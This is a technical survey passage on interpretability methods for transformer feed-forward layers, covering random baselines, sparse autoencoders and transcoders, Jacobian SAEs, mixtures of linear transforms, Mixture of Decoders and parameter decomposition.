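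*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis detected responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It gives a similar example from language models, in which a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. The paper recommends drawing the random baseline repeatedly and counting how often it does at least as well as the real model. With $B$ draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 draws. Rotating a layer's activations or re-initialising one block needs no retraining and takes at most one run of the model per draw, unless the analysis itself involves training something.

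### Singular values of a random matrix

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, use a standard result about large random matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law. If an $m \times n$ matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $m$ is at most $n$, nearly all its singular values lie between

$$s_{\pm}=\sigma\sqrt{n}\,\big(1\pm\sqrt{m/n}\big).$$

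A random 768 by 3,072 matrix with entry variance 1/3072 has $\sigma\sqrt n = 1$ and $\sqrt{m/n} = 0.5$, so its singular values run from about 0.5 to 1.5. Its exact rank is 768. The squared singular values sum to about 768 and the largest is about 2.25, so the stable rank is about 341. The participation ratio is about 614. A trained matrix of this shape with a stable rank of 300 is therefore only slightly more concentrated than a random one. The Jacobian of a random layer with half of its 3,072 neurons on has a lower participation ratio, about 307, because it is a product of two matrices.

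The edges depend on the variance, which a researcher must estimate from a trained matrix that may also contain learned structure. Suppose the random matrix above gains a single singular value of 20. The average squared entry rises by about half, and a baseline matched to that average has edges at 0.62 and 1.85 instead of 0.5 and 1.5. Learned singular values between 1.5 and 1.85 would then be mistaken for noise, while random ones between 0.5 and 0.62 would look unusually small. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the variance from the median squared singular value, which one outlier barely affects. It describes the threshold as approximate, because trained spectra may have heavy tails. Shuffling a matrix's own entries gives a baseline without assuming a distribution for the weights.

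*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) concluded from such comparisons that most of a trained matrix remains random and that a few large singular values hold what it has learned. Staats and colleagues found that this is incomplete for transformers. In the tenth block of Pythia-410m, both feed-forward matrices had outliers among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. They also computed the largest cosine between each input-side singular vector and any principal direction of the layer's inputs. For one feed-forward matrix in BERT, these cosines exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum. For random vectors in 768 dimensions, the largest of 768 cosines would be roughly 0.12.

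Staats and colleagues matched the baseline to each matrix's own variance, so some of the small outliers could come from the artefact just described. The alignment with the inputs is separate evidence that they are real. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate matrix and $W_{\text{in}}$ had the same alignment for small singular values, but $W_{\text{out}}$ had very little.

### Overlap between random subspaces

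Researchers often want to know whether two sets of directions, such as the top singular vectors of two layers, span similar subspaces. If $u_1,\dots,u_k$ and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the normalised overlap is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(u_i\cdot v_j)^2,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its value for random subspaces follows from symmetry. The squared length of a unit vector is 1, and on average a random subspace captures the fraction $k/d$ of it. *Stochastic hierarchical data-driven optimization* (2026), a paper on modelling plasma reactions, uses the same fact to justify searching in random subspaces. Averaging over the $k$ vectors leaves $k/d$. With $k = 10$ and $d = 768$ the expected overlap is 0.013, with a standard deviation of about 0.002.

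An overlap of 0.02 is then statistically distinguishable from chance but still close to zero. An overlap of 0.1 is almost eight times the random value, but it may only reflect where the activations lie. If both subspaces sit inside the same 100 dimensions, chance alone gives 10/100, or 0.1. A fairer baseline draws random directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the layer's activations, so that directions with more variance come up more often.

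A partly trained checkpoint is also a poor baseline if it is too close to the model under study. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) notes that lowering the learning rate can push the overlap between two consecutive checkpoints arbitrarily close to 1, since the weights then barely move. The paper therefore also measures how fast the subspace changes relative to the distance between the two sets of weights.

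### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The best-known warning about baselines in this field comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

- The original weights from before any training.
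- Gaussian weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix, including the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens).
- The same Gaussian weights, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place.
- The trained model with a fresh Gaussian vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurs, as a control.

Llama-3.1-70B scored the interpretability of SAE features by describing what activates each feature, then judging from the description whether highlighted tokens were the activating ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider at the smallest model sizes. The randomised models with matched variance resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained weights did, which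 is a practical reason to match weight size.

The control may have failed because a random transformer still gives each token a consistent vector, and language models can easily describe a feature that responds to one word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained model and was generally lower in the randomised ones. Their toy experiments also suggest that a random feed-forward network preserves sparse structure in its inputs and may add some of its own. They leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models, but claim that the average score does not show it.

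Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. For one test, they built synthetic data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. All the features were equally common, and on average 20 were active at a time. Three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but one of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, the fourth design recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

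On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues' most successful baseline kept the cosine between each SAE output direction and its random starting value at 0.8 or above. It scored 0.88 on interpretability against 0.90 for full training, and did as well or better on a test of editing one fact while leaving others alone. The constraint is loose, because a direction that drifts this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With the output directions frozen, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, and explained variance in another design fell from 0.85 to 0.58. These results show that the standard scores are weak tests, although fully random directions did worse on most of them. Korznikov and colleagues did not run transcoders, which are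 closer to the question of reuse.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

The method of Farnik and colleagues does distinguish trained from random layers, at least on their measure. Their SAEs for a feed-forward layer's input $x$ and output $y$ train together, and each keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations at a token. The pair turns the layer into a function from input features to output features: decode the input features into a vector, run the layer on it, and encode the result. Write $J^s_{ij}$ for the rate at which output feature $i$ changes with input feature $j$. The loss is

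$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|J^s_{ij}\big|,$$

where MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the Jacobian. With $\lambda = 0$ the result is two ordinary SAEs.

With 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full set of Jacobians has about a trillion entries. But only $k$ input features and $k$ output features are active at any token, and the entries for all the others are zero. At $k = 32$ that leaves 1,024 entries per token, a millionfold reduction. These have a simple formula for layers without gates:

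$$J^s_{\text{active}} = E\,W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(a)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}\,D,$$

where $E$ holds the $k$ active rows of the output SAE's encoder and $D$ the $k$ active columns of the input SAE's decoder. The middle three factors are the layer's ordinary Jacobian, so $J^s$ is the same local map written in terms of features. Training a pair on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, against 33 for one ordinary SAE.

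Farnik and colleagues ran the method on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In Pythia-410m, $\lambda = 0.5$ made the Jacobian far sparser than that of ordinary SAEs, and the model predicted text only slightly worse from the reconstructions. One of the strongest connections linked an input feature and an output feature that both respond to the first part of contractions such as "didn't" and "couldn't".

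Farnik and colleagues then compared the trained model with a randomly re-initialised one by measuring the share of the $k^2$ entries whose absolute value exceeded various thresholds. The trained model had fewer large entries with either kind of SAE, and the Jacobian penalty had a larger effect on the trained model than on the random one. The same held in a layer of Pythia-70m. They conclude that sparse Jacobians reflect structure the model learned.

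Farnik and colleagues also classified how an output feature responds when one input feature varies and the others are held fixed. In a sample of 10,000 feature pairs, the response was a straight line in 88% of cases. In 10% it was flat up to a threshold and then jumped to a straight line, and in 2% it fitted neither shape. The Jacobian was accurate for 97.7% of pairs in the first section's check, and most of the failures occurred when the input feature started just above such a threshold, so that lowering it by 1 switched the output feature off. A near-linear response by itself is probably not evidence of learning, because changing one feature shifts the inputs of thousands of neurons slightly, and a random layer would also smooth over their individual thresholds.

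### The scale objection

Counting Jacobian entries above a fixed threshold can make a layer seem sparser when only the scale of its output has changed, as a critic pointed out soon after the paper appeared. If training just multiplied a feed-forward layer's output by a small constant, every entry would shrink by the same factor and fewer would exceed the threshold, even though the layer's computation was otherwise unchanged.

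Four Jacobian entries of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, each for a different output feature, all exceed a threshold of 0.01. If the layer's values are scaled down to a fifth, none do. The critic suggested reporting a measure that ignores scale, such as kurtosis (which is large when a few entries are much bigger than the rest) or the ratio of the sum of absolute values to the square root of the sum of squares. For four entries, that ratio ranges from 1 when only one is nonzero to 2 when all are equal. In this example it is 1.91 both before and after scaling.

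These measures still depend on the basis, as the critic also noted. If we stretched all the model's activations tenfold along the first output feature's direction and adjusted later layers to compensate, retrained SAEs would find the same feature with activations ten times larger. The first entry would become 0.4 and the ratio would fall to 1.17, so the Jacobian would look much sparser even though the model's computation had not changed. Dividing each feature's activations by their standard deviation would remove this effect, but a linear change of basis that mixes several directions could still alter the result.

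The paper's lead author largely agreed. The paper examines scale by computing several norms of the Jacobian. If the entries had only shrunk, all the norms would have fallen by the same proportion, but the norms that depend on many small entries fell much more than those that depend on the few largest. However, that comparison is between Jacobian SAEs and ordinary SAEs, not between trained and random models. The author thinks dividing by the root of the sum of squares gives too much weight to the many ordinary entries, and that dividing by a norm dominated by the largest entries would be better. The author also said that the comparison with random models was not a central claim and deserved more data. Until someone repeats that comparison with a scale-free measure, it is suggestive evidence of learned structure in these layers.

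### What random layers can already do

A transformer with random inner layers can still perform useful computation. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze all the inner layers of a two-layer transformer at random values and trained only its embeddings and output matrix. With 1,024 dimensions, the model reached 100% accuracy on adding two numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, finding the value paired with a marker earlier in the text, and checking whether parentheses balance. For modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as they do in fully trained models.

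They explain this as subspace selection, in which training the embeddings steers the activations into a low-dimensional subspace where the random layers already perform the right computation. This requires enough width. With only 16 dimensions, the random model's accuracy on modular addition was 1.3%, against 97.2% for a fully trained one. A circular, low-dimensional computation passing through a feed-forward layer therefore doesn't prove that the layer's weights learned it, since the learning may have happened in the embeddings.

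Random layers were much worse at memorising. On a table of arbitrary associations, the frozen model of Zhong and Andreas stored 0.41 bits per trainable parameter and the fully trained one 2.88. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze the feed-forward layers but trained everything else:

| Model | Retrieval accuracy | Memorisation accuracy | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
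|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| Feed-forward layers frozen at random | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Attention's query and key weights (which decide where each token looks) frozen at random | 97% | 69% | 2.25 |

In these tasks the learned weights of the feed-forward layers matter most for storing arbitrary facts, which supports the view that these layers act as a table. However, the tasks are small, and freezing the feed-forward layers halves the number of trainable parameters, so the drop in accuracy partly reflects lost capacity. The drop in bits per parameter is harder to explain by lost capacity. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained from scratch on sequence classification. On all but one task, freezing attention at its random initial weights made little difference, but freezing the feed-forward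 layers as well usually lowered performance.

The behaviour of a random baseline depends on its depth. Dong and colleagues found that a random transformer with trained embeddings solved ten-digit addition perfectly with 2 layers but scored 23.5% with 8. They attribute this to representation collapse, in which the vectors at different token positions become more alike as they pass through random layers. The covariance between positions rose in their measurements from 0.002 with 2 layers to 0.054 with 32. A deep random transformer may therefore show low-rank outputs and high overlap between inputs for reasons unrelated to the feed-forward layer under study. Re-initialising only that layer in the trained model avoids the problem, because the layer still receives normal inputs.

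### Reporting a baseline

Even large effects can vanish under a stricter baseline. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data, and at least 15 showed large effects that disappeared under strict controls. One effect was positive in all six splits of the data but survived the controls in only one. The paper compares each result with the 95th percentile of its strictest baseline, and reports the margin. A report on a feed-forward layer could do the same, and include:

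- The explanation that each baseline is meant to exclude, and which properties of the trained layer it keeps.
- How the variance was matched, and at least one measure that does not change when the layer's output is rescaled.
- Whether the whole analysis ran again on the baseline, including any training of SAEs or transcoders and any search for good settings.
- The number of random draws and their spread, with the raw values for the real and random layers side by side.
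- Results for the layer re-initialised on its own, with the model's real inputs, as well as for a fully random model.
- Results for the layer's own neurons, which are a harder baseline to beat than random directions.

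## Fitting a sparse set of linear transformations to a layer

Overlap scores can be evidence that a layer reuses transformations, but they don't identify those transformations. To find candidates, a researcher can train a substitute for the layer made of linear maps, each with a condition for applying it. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute of roughly this kind called a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), and Oldfield and colleagues built one called a Mixture of Decoders (MxD). Both approximate feed-forward layers more accurately than transcoders do.

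### Addition as a table and as a rotation

The transcoder feature for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)" fires only when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and it writes a fixed vector that represents 5. Covering every ordered pair of last digits takes 100 such features. Lindsey and colleagues expect that a transcoder covering all of a large model's computation would need an astronomical number of features and more parameters than the model itself.

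Models probably add more efficiently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models store numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating one number's position by the other's angle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. According to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire's plain account of its work on that paper, the model keeps a separate circle for a number's remainder after division by 2, by 5 and by 10. For 6 + 8, it finds 0 on the first circle and 4 on the other two.

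Feucht and colleagues traced these sums to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August, where it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then maps that to February. To confirm that the circles drive the answer, the researchers changed the activations along them, and the predicted month changed. They had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, which is why Goodfire calls the explanation incomplete.

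### Anthropic's mixture of linear transforms

A MOLT takes the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output as

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x .$$

The first factor is the gate. It projects the input onto the direction $e_t$, subtracts a threshold $b_t$, and applies a nonlinearity $\phi$ that is zero for most inputs. When the gate is nonzero, the transform applies the matrix $U_tV_t$ to the whole residual stream vector. $U_t$ is $d \times r_t$ and $V_t$ is $r_t \times d$, so their product has rank at most $r_t$.

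Training minimises the error in the layer's output plus a sparsity penalty on $\lVert U_tV_t\rVert_F\,\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)$, summed over transforms. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Without the norm, training could make every gate ten times smaller and every matrix ten times larger, which would lower the penalty without changing the output.

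The norm also affects how general the transforms become. Suppose the stream holds two digits, each as a point on its own circle, with digit $k$ at $36k$ degrees. Write $a$ for the first digit's unit vector, $a_\perp$ for the same vector turned by 90 degrees, and $\beta$ for the second digit's angle. The vector for the sum is then

$$\cos\beta\;a+\sin\beta\;a_\perp .$$

A MOLT can compute this in at least three ways. It can use one rank-one map for each pair of digits, one rotation for each value of the second digit, or four maps that send $a$ to $a$, $-a$, $a_\perp$ and $-a_\perp$, with gates equal to the positive parts of $\cos\beta$, $-\cos\beta$, $\sin\beta$ and $-\sin\beta$. For 6 + 9, $\beta$ is 324 degrees, with cosine 0.81 and sine −0.59, so the first and fourth gates open. The gated outputs of those two maps add up to a point at 180 degrees, the position of the digit 5.

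| Description of the same sum | Transforms | Active at once | Penalty per token | Parameters, including gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per pair | 100 | 1 | 1.00 | about $300d$ |
| One rotation per second digit | 10 | 1 | 1.41 | about $50d$ |
| Four fixed maps | 4 | 1 or 2 | 1.41 to 1.98 | about $20d$ |

All three are exact for every pair of digits, so each gives a defensible count of the transformations the layer uses. The table has the lowest penalty, because a map that serves one input needs a Frobenius norm of only 1, while a map that treats $r$ directions equally has a norm of $\sqrt r$. The four shared maps have the fewest parameters. Training therefore favours the table when there are plenty of spare transforms and reuse when there are few. Lindsey and colleagues also mention a tanh penalty, which levels off for large values and would narrow the gap in penalty.

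### Ranks, parameters and fit

Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, with transforms of five different ranks. They used $N$ transforms of rank 512 and doubled the number each time the rank halved, ending with $16N$ transforms of rank 32. A mixture of ranks did better than a single rank at the same number of parameters, though they did not explore the options fully.

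This allocation has $31N$ transforms. Each of the five sizes contributes a total rank of $512N$, so the ranks sum to $2560N$, an average of 83 per transform. A rank-$r$ transform stores $2dr$ numbers in its two matrices and about $d$ in its gate, so the whole MOLT has roughly

$$2d\cdot 2560N+31Nd=5151\,Nd$$

parameters. A transcoder feature has about $2d$, so the MOLT costs as much as a transcoder with about $2576N$ features. For a layer with $d=1024$ and 4,096 neurons, a MOLT with as many parameters as the layer itself would have about 50 transforms.

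Lindsey and colleagues trained far larger MOLTs. They fitted MOLTs and transcoders with matched parameter counts to the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, doubling both the parameters and the training steps at each increase in scale. Their largest transcoders had about 10 million features, equivalent in parameters to about 120,000 transforms. The smallest runs used 1/1,024 of the compute and 1/32 of the parameters, or about 3,800 transforms. At the same L0 (the average number of active units), the smallest MOLTs had a lower reconstruction error than the largest transcoders. The transcoders' error seemed to level off as they grew, possibly because of poor tuning, while the MOLTs' error did not.

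Measuring sparsity by L0 favors MOLTs in this comparison. One active transcoder feature uses $2d$ parameters, while one active transform uses between 65 and 1,025 times $d$, depending on its rank. At the same L0, a MOLT can therefore use hundreds of times as many parameters on a token as a transcoder. Comparing error against total active rank would be fairer. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a MOLT can also apply a fixed matrix to nearly every input by keeping one transform active, which adds only one to L0.

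### Matching the layer's Jacobians

A substitute for a layer can match its outputs but compute them differently. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) gives a small example in which a transcoder is trained to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. In 5% of the training data, the input was the same point $p$, with ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$, although the original layer does not treat this point specially.

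The two Jacobians at $p$ differ even though the outputs agree. In the original layer, each of the three outputs depends only on its own input, but through the memorised feature, each depends equally on all three inputs. The overlap between the Jacobians over those coordinates is $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. When Olah added the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss, the memorised feature disappeared.

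Lindsey and colleagues ran this comparison on an 18-layer model from their earlier work, and had not yet run it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They computed the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the substitute and the real layer at each data point, then averaged the results. MOLTs scored substantially higher than transcoders at the same L0. The transcoders' score got worse as the transcoders got larger, while the MOLTs' score was more stable.

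Lindsey and colleagues trace the gap to rank. The Jacobian of the MOLT is

$$J(x)=\sum_t U_t\Big[\phi(g_t)\,V_t+\phi'(g_t)\,(V_tx)\,e_t^\top\Big],\qquad g_t=e_t\cdot x-b_t,$$

so each active transform can add up to $r_t$ to the rank. Ten active transforms of rank 32 allow a rank of 320, whereas ten active transcoder features allow 10. This makes the MOLTs' advantage less surprising, and Olah gives a reason to doubt that a higher match is always better. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian should have one large singular value and nine small ones that are side effects of superposition. A substitute with rank to spare may reproduce those side effects too.

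It is harder to describe what the transforms do than when they act. One high-rank transform switches on at full stops and another on Spanish text, and the higher-rank transforms tend to be active more often. To find out what a transform does, Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that interacted most strongly through that transform. They found the pairs hard to interpret, and had more success with attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on a single prompt. Even in these graphs, some transforms seemed to repeat the features they carried. For example, a "France" transform linked a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which is close to an entry in a lookup table.

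### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues start from the mixture of experts, a layer built from many sublayers ("experts") and a gate that picks a few for each token. They keep a dense hidden layer $z$ with as many neurons as the original, and replace the single output matrix with a weighted sum of many:

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n\,W_n^\top z,\qquad W_n=D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n).$$

The gate computes one coefficient $a_n$ per expert from the input, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. All experts share the matrix $D$, which has one row per neuron and one column per output coordinate. Each expert has its own list $c_n$ of $d$ multipliers, one for each output coordinate. Without this sharing, the 86,015 experts trained for Llama-3.2-3B would need 2.16 trillion parameters for a single layer.

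They prove that this saving does not reduce rank if no entry of $c_n$ is zero. In that case $\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$ is invertible, so $W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$ has the same rank as $D$. In trained MxDs, the first 2,000 experts had on average 99% of the maximum rank. This is exact rank, which counts singular values too small to matter, and a random $D$ would also give high-rank experts.

The expert counts come from matching parameters with transcoders, whose width Oldfield and colleagues set to 32 times that of the residual stream.

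| Base model | Neurons in the layer | Transcoder features | MxD experts | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 3,072 | 24,576 | 21,490 | 37.7 million |
| Pythia-410M | 4,096 | 32,768 | 28,658 | 67 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 65,536 | 57,330 | 268 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,192 | 98,304 | 86,015 | 604 million |

An expert and a transcoder feature each have about $2d$ parameters, but the MxD also has a dense hidden layer. In the first three models, the number of experts is therefore almost exactly the number of transcoder features minus the number of neurons. Llama's gated hidden layer has 1.5 times as many parameters per neuron, and subtracting 1.5 times the number of neurons gives 86,016, one more than the reported number of experts.

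Oldfield and colleagues compared MxDs with ordinary transcoders and with skip transcoders, which add a matrix $S$ that acts on every input:

$$\hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+Sx .$$

They trained 108 substitute layers on 480 million tokens of web text each, put them into the models, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. MxDs worsened prediction less than both kinds of transcoder at every sparsity level, although skip transcoders have more parameters. At the smallest values of $K$, the MxDs' reconstruction error was up to ten times lower than the transcoders'. Text generated with an MxD in place also stayed identical to the original continuation for longer. Single experts detected topics, languages and similar features of text about as well as single transcoder features did.

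### What the shared matrix does

The good fit says less about the layer's structure than it might seem to. Because all experts use $D$, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=(C^\top a)\odot(D^\top z),$$

where the rows of $C$ are the lists $c_n$. The second factor is an ordinary feed-forward layer of the original size. The experts only rescale its output, coordinate by coordinate. If one expert had a list of ones and a constant coefficient, and the others contributed nothing, the MxD could copy the original layer exactly. It would then have a perfect score and no decomposition at all.

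The trained MxDs did not reach that solution, but they seem to tend towards it. In Llama, giving the MxD the same kind of gated hidden layer as the original cut the reconstruction error almost tenfold compared with a plain ReLU or GELU layer (GELU is another smooth variant of ReLU). That reduction is about as large as the biggest gain over transcoders, so much of the MxD's accuracy may come from having the same kind of hidden layer as the original.

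A shared expert also emerged in training without being designed in. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, the gate sent every token in an example prompt through the same top expert, which left the other $K-1$ active experts free to specialise. Oldfield and colleagues could remove the shared expert by drawing $K$ at random between 16 and 48 during training instead of fixing it at 32, and the error barely changed. Since the layer can be described about equally well without a shared expert, finding one is not clear evidence that the layer itself reuses a single transformation for every input.

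Other designs include a shared part. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) approximated middle layers of small models with mixtures of single-neuron experts. For Pythia-70M, a mixture with 256 active experts left 3.0% of the output's variance unexplained, while one with 128 active experts and 128 always-active neurons left 2.3%.

### Low rank or full rank

MOLTs are based on the assumption that useful transformations have low rank, partly because thousands of independent full-rank matrices would need too many parameters. Lindsey and colleagues also suspect that low rank encourages each transform to do one narrow, interpretable job, but they are not confident of this. By contrast, Oldfield and colleagues argue that faithfully imitating an existing layer requires full-rank experts.

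Their main evidence is an experiment with a different factorisation, which let them lower the rank $R$ while keeping the parameter count fixed. The substitutes did well when $R$ was close to the width of the stream and clearly worse when it was lower, though still much better than transcoders. But every output in that design is a weighted sum of the same $R$ vectors, so lowering $R$ confines the whole layer's output to $R$ dimensions. Feed-forward outputs need almost all of their dimensions, so performance would drop even if each transformation had low rank, provided that different ones wrote to different subspaces. MOLTs allow that, so the experiment is not evidence against them.

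The two groups also measure the rank of different things. A MOLT transform acts on the residual stream vector, while an MxD expert acts on the hidden neurons after the nonlinearity and is not a linear map of the layer's input. When few neurons are active, even a full-rank MxD expert gives a low-rank local map.

MxDs and MOLTs differ most in how much sharing they build in. Every MxD expert is the same matrix $D$ with its columns rescaled, so the 21,490 experts for GPT-2 span at most 768 dimensions in the space of matrices. A MOLT's transforms share no parameters, so any similarity between them has to come from training. The two would therefore give different counts of distinct transformations even before being fitted to data.

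### Counting transformations

A sparse substitute can also split a single transformation into thousands of parts. Boix-Adsera proves this for layers whose inputs are sparse combinations of nearly perpendicular dictionary vectors $v_i$. If a layer multiplies every input by one matrix $A$, expert $i$ of the substitute can compute $A v_i\,(v_i\cdot x)$, the output for the part of the input along $v_i$, and the active experts together give approximately $Ax$. If the dictionary consists of the $d$ coordinate directions and each input lies along one of them, $d$ experts reproduce the layer exactly with one active at a time.

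The sparsity in this example comes from the inputs. Boix-Adsera tested whether the same is true of real layers by replacing their recorded inputs with Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. On real inputs, sparse substitutes explained much more of the output than dense ones with the same number of active neurons, and in some cases matched a dense substitute with eight times as many. On the Gaussian inputs, the sparse substitutes had no significant advantage. Neither Lindsey and colleagues nor Oldfield and colleagues report a control of this kind, or a fit to a layer with random weights.

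Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, trained language models from scratch with feed-forward layers that are mixtures of rank-one linear maps. A gate picks eight maps for each token from a large pool in each of several parallel channels. The maps have no nonlinearity of their own, and adding one raised a 1.2-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to at least 20.6.

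Schug then asked whether a four-layer model trained on children's stories reuses its combinations of maps. Names of characters activated similar combinations, as did punctuation marks and forms of "to be". The combination for "dog" resembled those for other animals, but the one for "wore" had no close neighbours. This is direct evidence of sharing among related words but weaker evidence of a general operation, because even a random gate picks similar maps for similar input vectors. The model was also built to work this way, so the result does not show that ordinary layers do.

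MOLT seems to have had little direct follow-up. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still relies on the 2025 note and its example of addition as a rotation. The open-source library *crosslayer transcoder*, which is in early development, lists MOLT among its finished architectures.

An experiment to measure the number of transformations in a layer would need test layers where that number is known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds a transformer whose feed-forward layers output a sparse sum of known vectors. Transcoders recovered these vectors better than SAEs did, with 3.8 times less reconstruction error. But vectors are the kind of unit transcoders already look for, so this doesn't test whether a method can count transformations. To test that, a researcher could build layers that apply 4, 40 or 400 known low-rank maps under known conditions, and feed them activations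 recorded from a real model.

The next step would be to fit MOLTs of increasing size, merge transforms whose matrices overlap almost completely, and plot the number that remain against the parameter budget. If the method works, the curves should flatten near 4, 40 and 400. Two more layers would test for the failures above. The count should stay at one for a layer that applies a single full-rank matrix, and keep rising for a layer that is a table of thousands of unrelated entries. A curve that flattens on a real layer would count as an estimate only if the method passed these tests. If the count for the real layer kept growing in proportion to $N$, it would reflect the budget.

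The addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B offers a smaller test in a model not built for the purpose. A MOLT fitted to layer 18 could describe what the 28 neurons do with a few rotation-like maps used for both numbers and months, or with separate entries for each pair of digits and each task. The table of the three descriptions above suggests that which description the MOLT gives may depend on the budget, so the fit would need repeating at several sizes and penalty strengths.

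## Splitting the weights into rank-one parts

A MOLT's transforms are new matrices trained to fit a layer's inputs and outputs, so their number can depend as much on the parameter budget as on the layer. Parameter decomposition works on the model's own weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and searches for a sum in which each input needs only a few terms. The terms run in the original architecture, with the same neurons and nonlinearity, so unlike a transcoder, the decomposition can't gain accuracy from a wider hidden layer.

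In recent versions each term is a rank-one matrix, called a subcomponent:

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^\top+\Delta .$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and the remainder $\Delta$ is $W$ minus the sum of the subcomponents. $C$ can exceed the rank of $W$, which lets the subcomponents represent overlapping features that the SVD can't separate.

Many sums give the same matrix, so the method needs rules for choosing one. The terms should add up to $W$, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Removing the terms an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's output on that input unchanged.

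The last rule excludes lookup tables. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show why with a deliberately useless decomposition. They create one component for each training input, which reproduces the model's output on that input by itself, and add a final component so that the sum exactly equals the model's weights. Each input needs only one component, but the decomposition is a table of the training data. It fails the rule because the output goes wrong when some of the other components stay switched on. The rule also lets researchers combine explanations, because the components that two inputs need should, taken together, still give the right output on both.

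### From gradient attributions to random masks

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component was a full set of weights for the whole network, and training used three loss terms. The first made the components sum to the real weights. The second used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, then trained a fixed number of top contributors, the active components, to reproduce the model's output by themselves. The third penalised the singular values of the active components, which pushes them towards low rank.

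Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they could work out. One network compresses five features into two dimensions, so its weight matrix has five columns but only rank two. Its natural components are five rank-one matrices, one per column. APD found all five with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but at only 89% of their correct length. Another network has a single feed-forward layer whose 50 neurons learn to approximate 100 functions of the form $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, one for each input feature. APD found a component for each function, though some components also included part of a second function.

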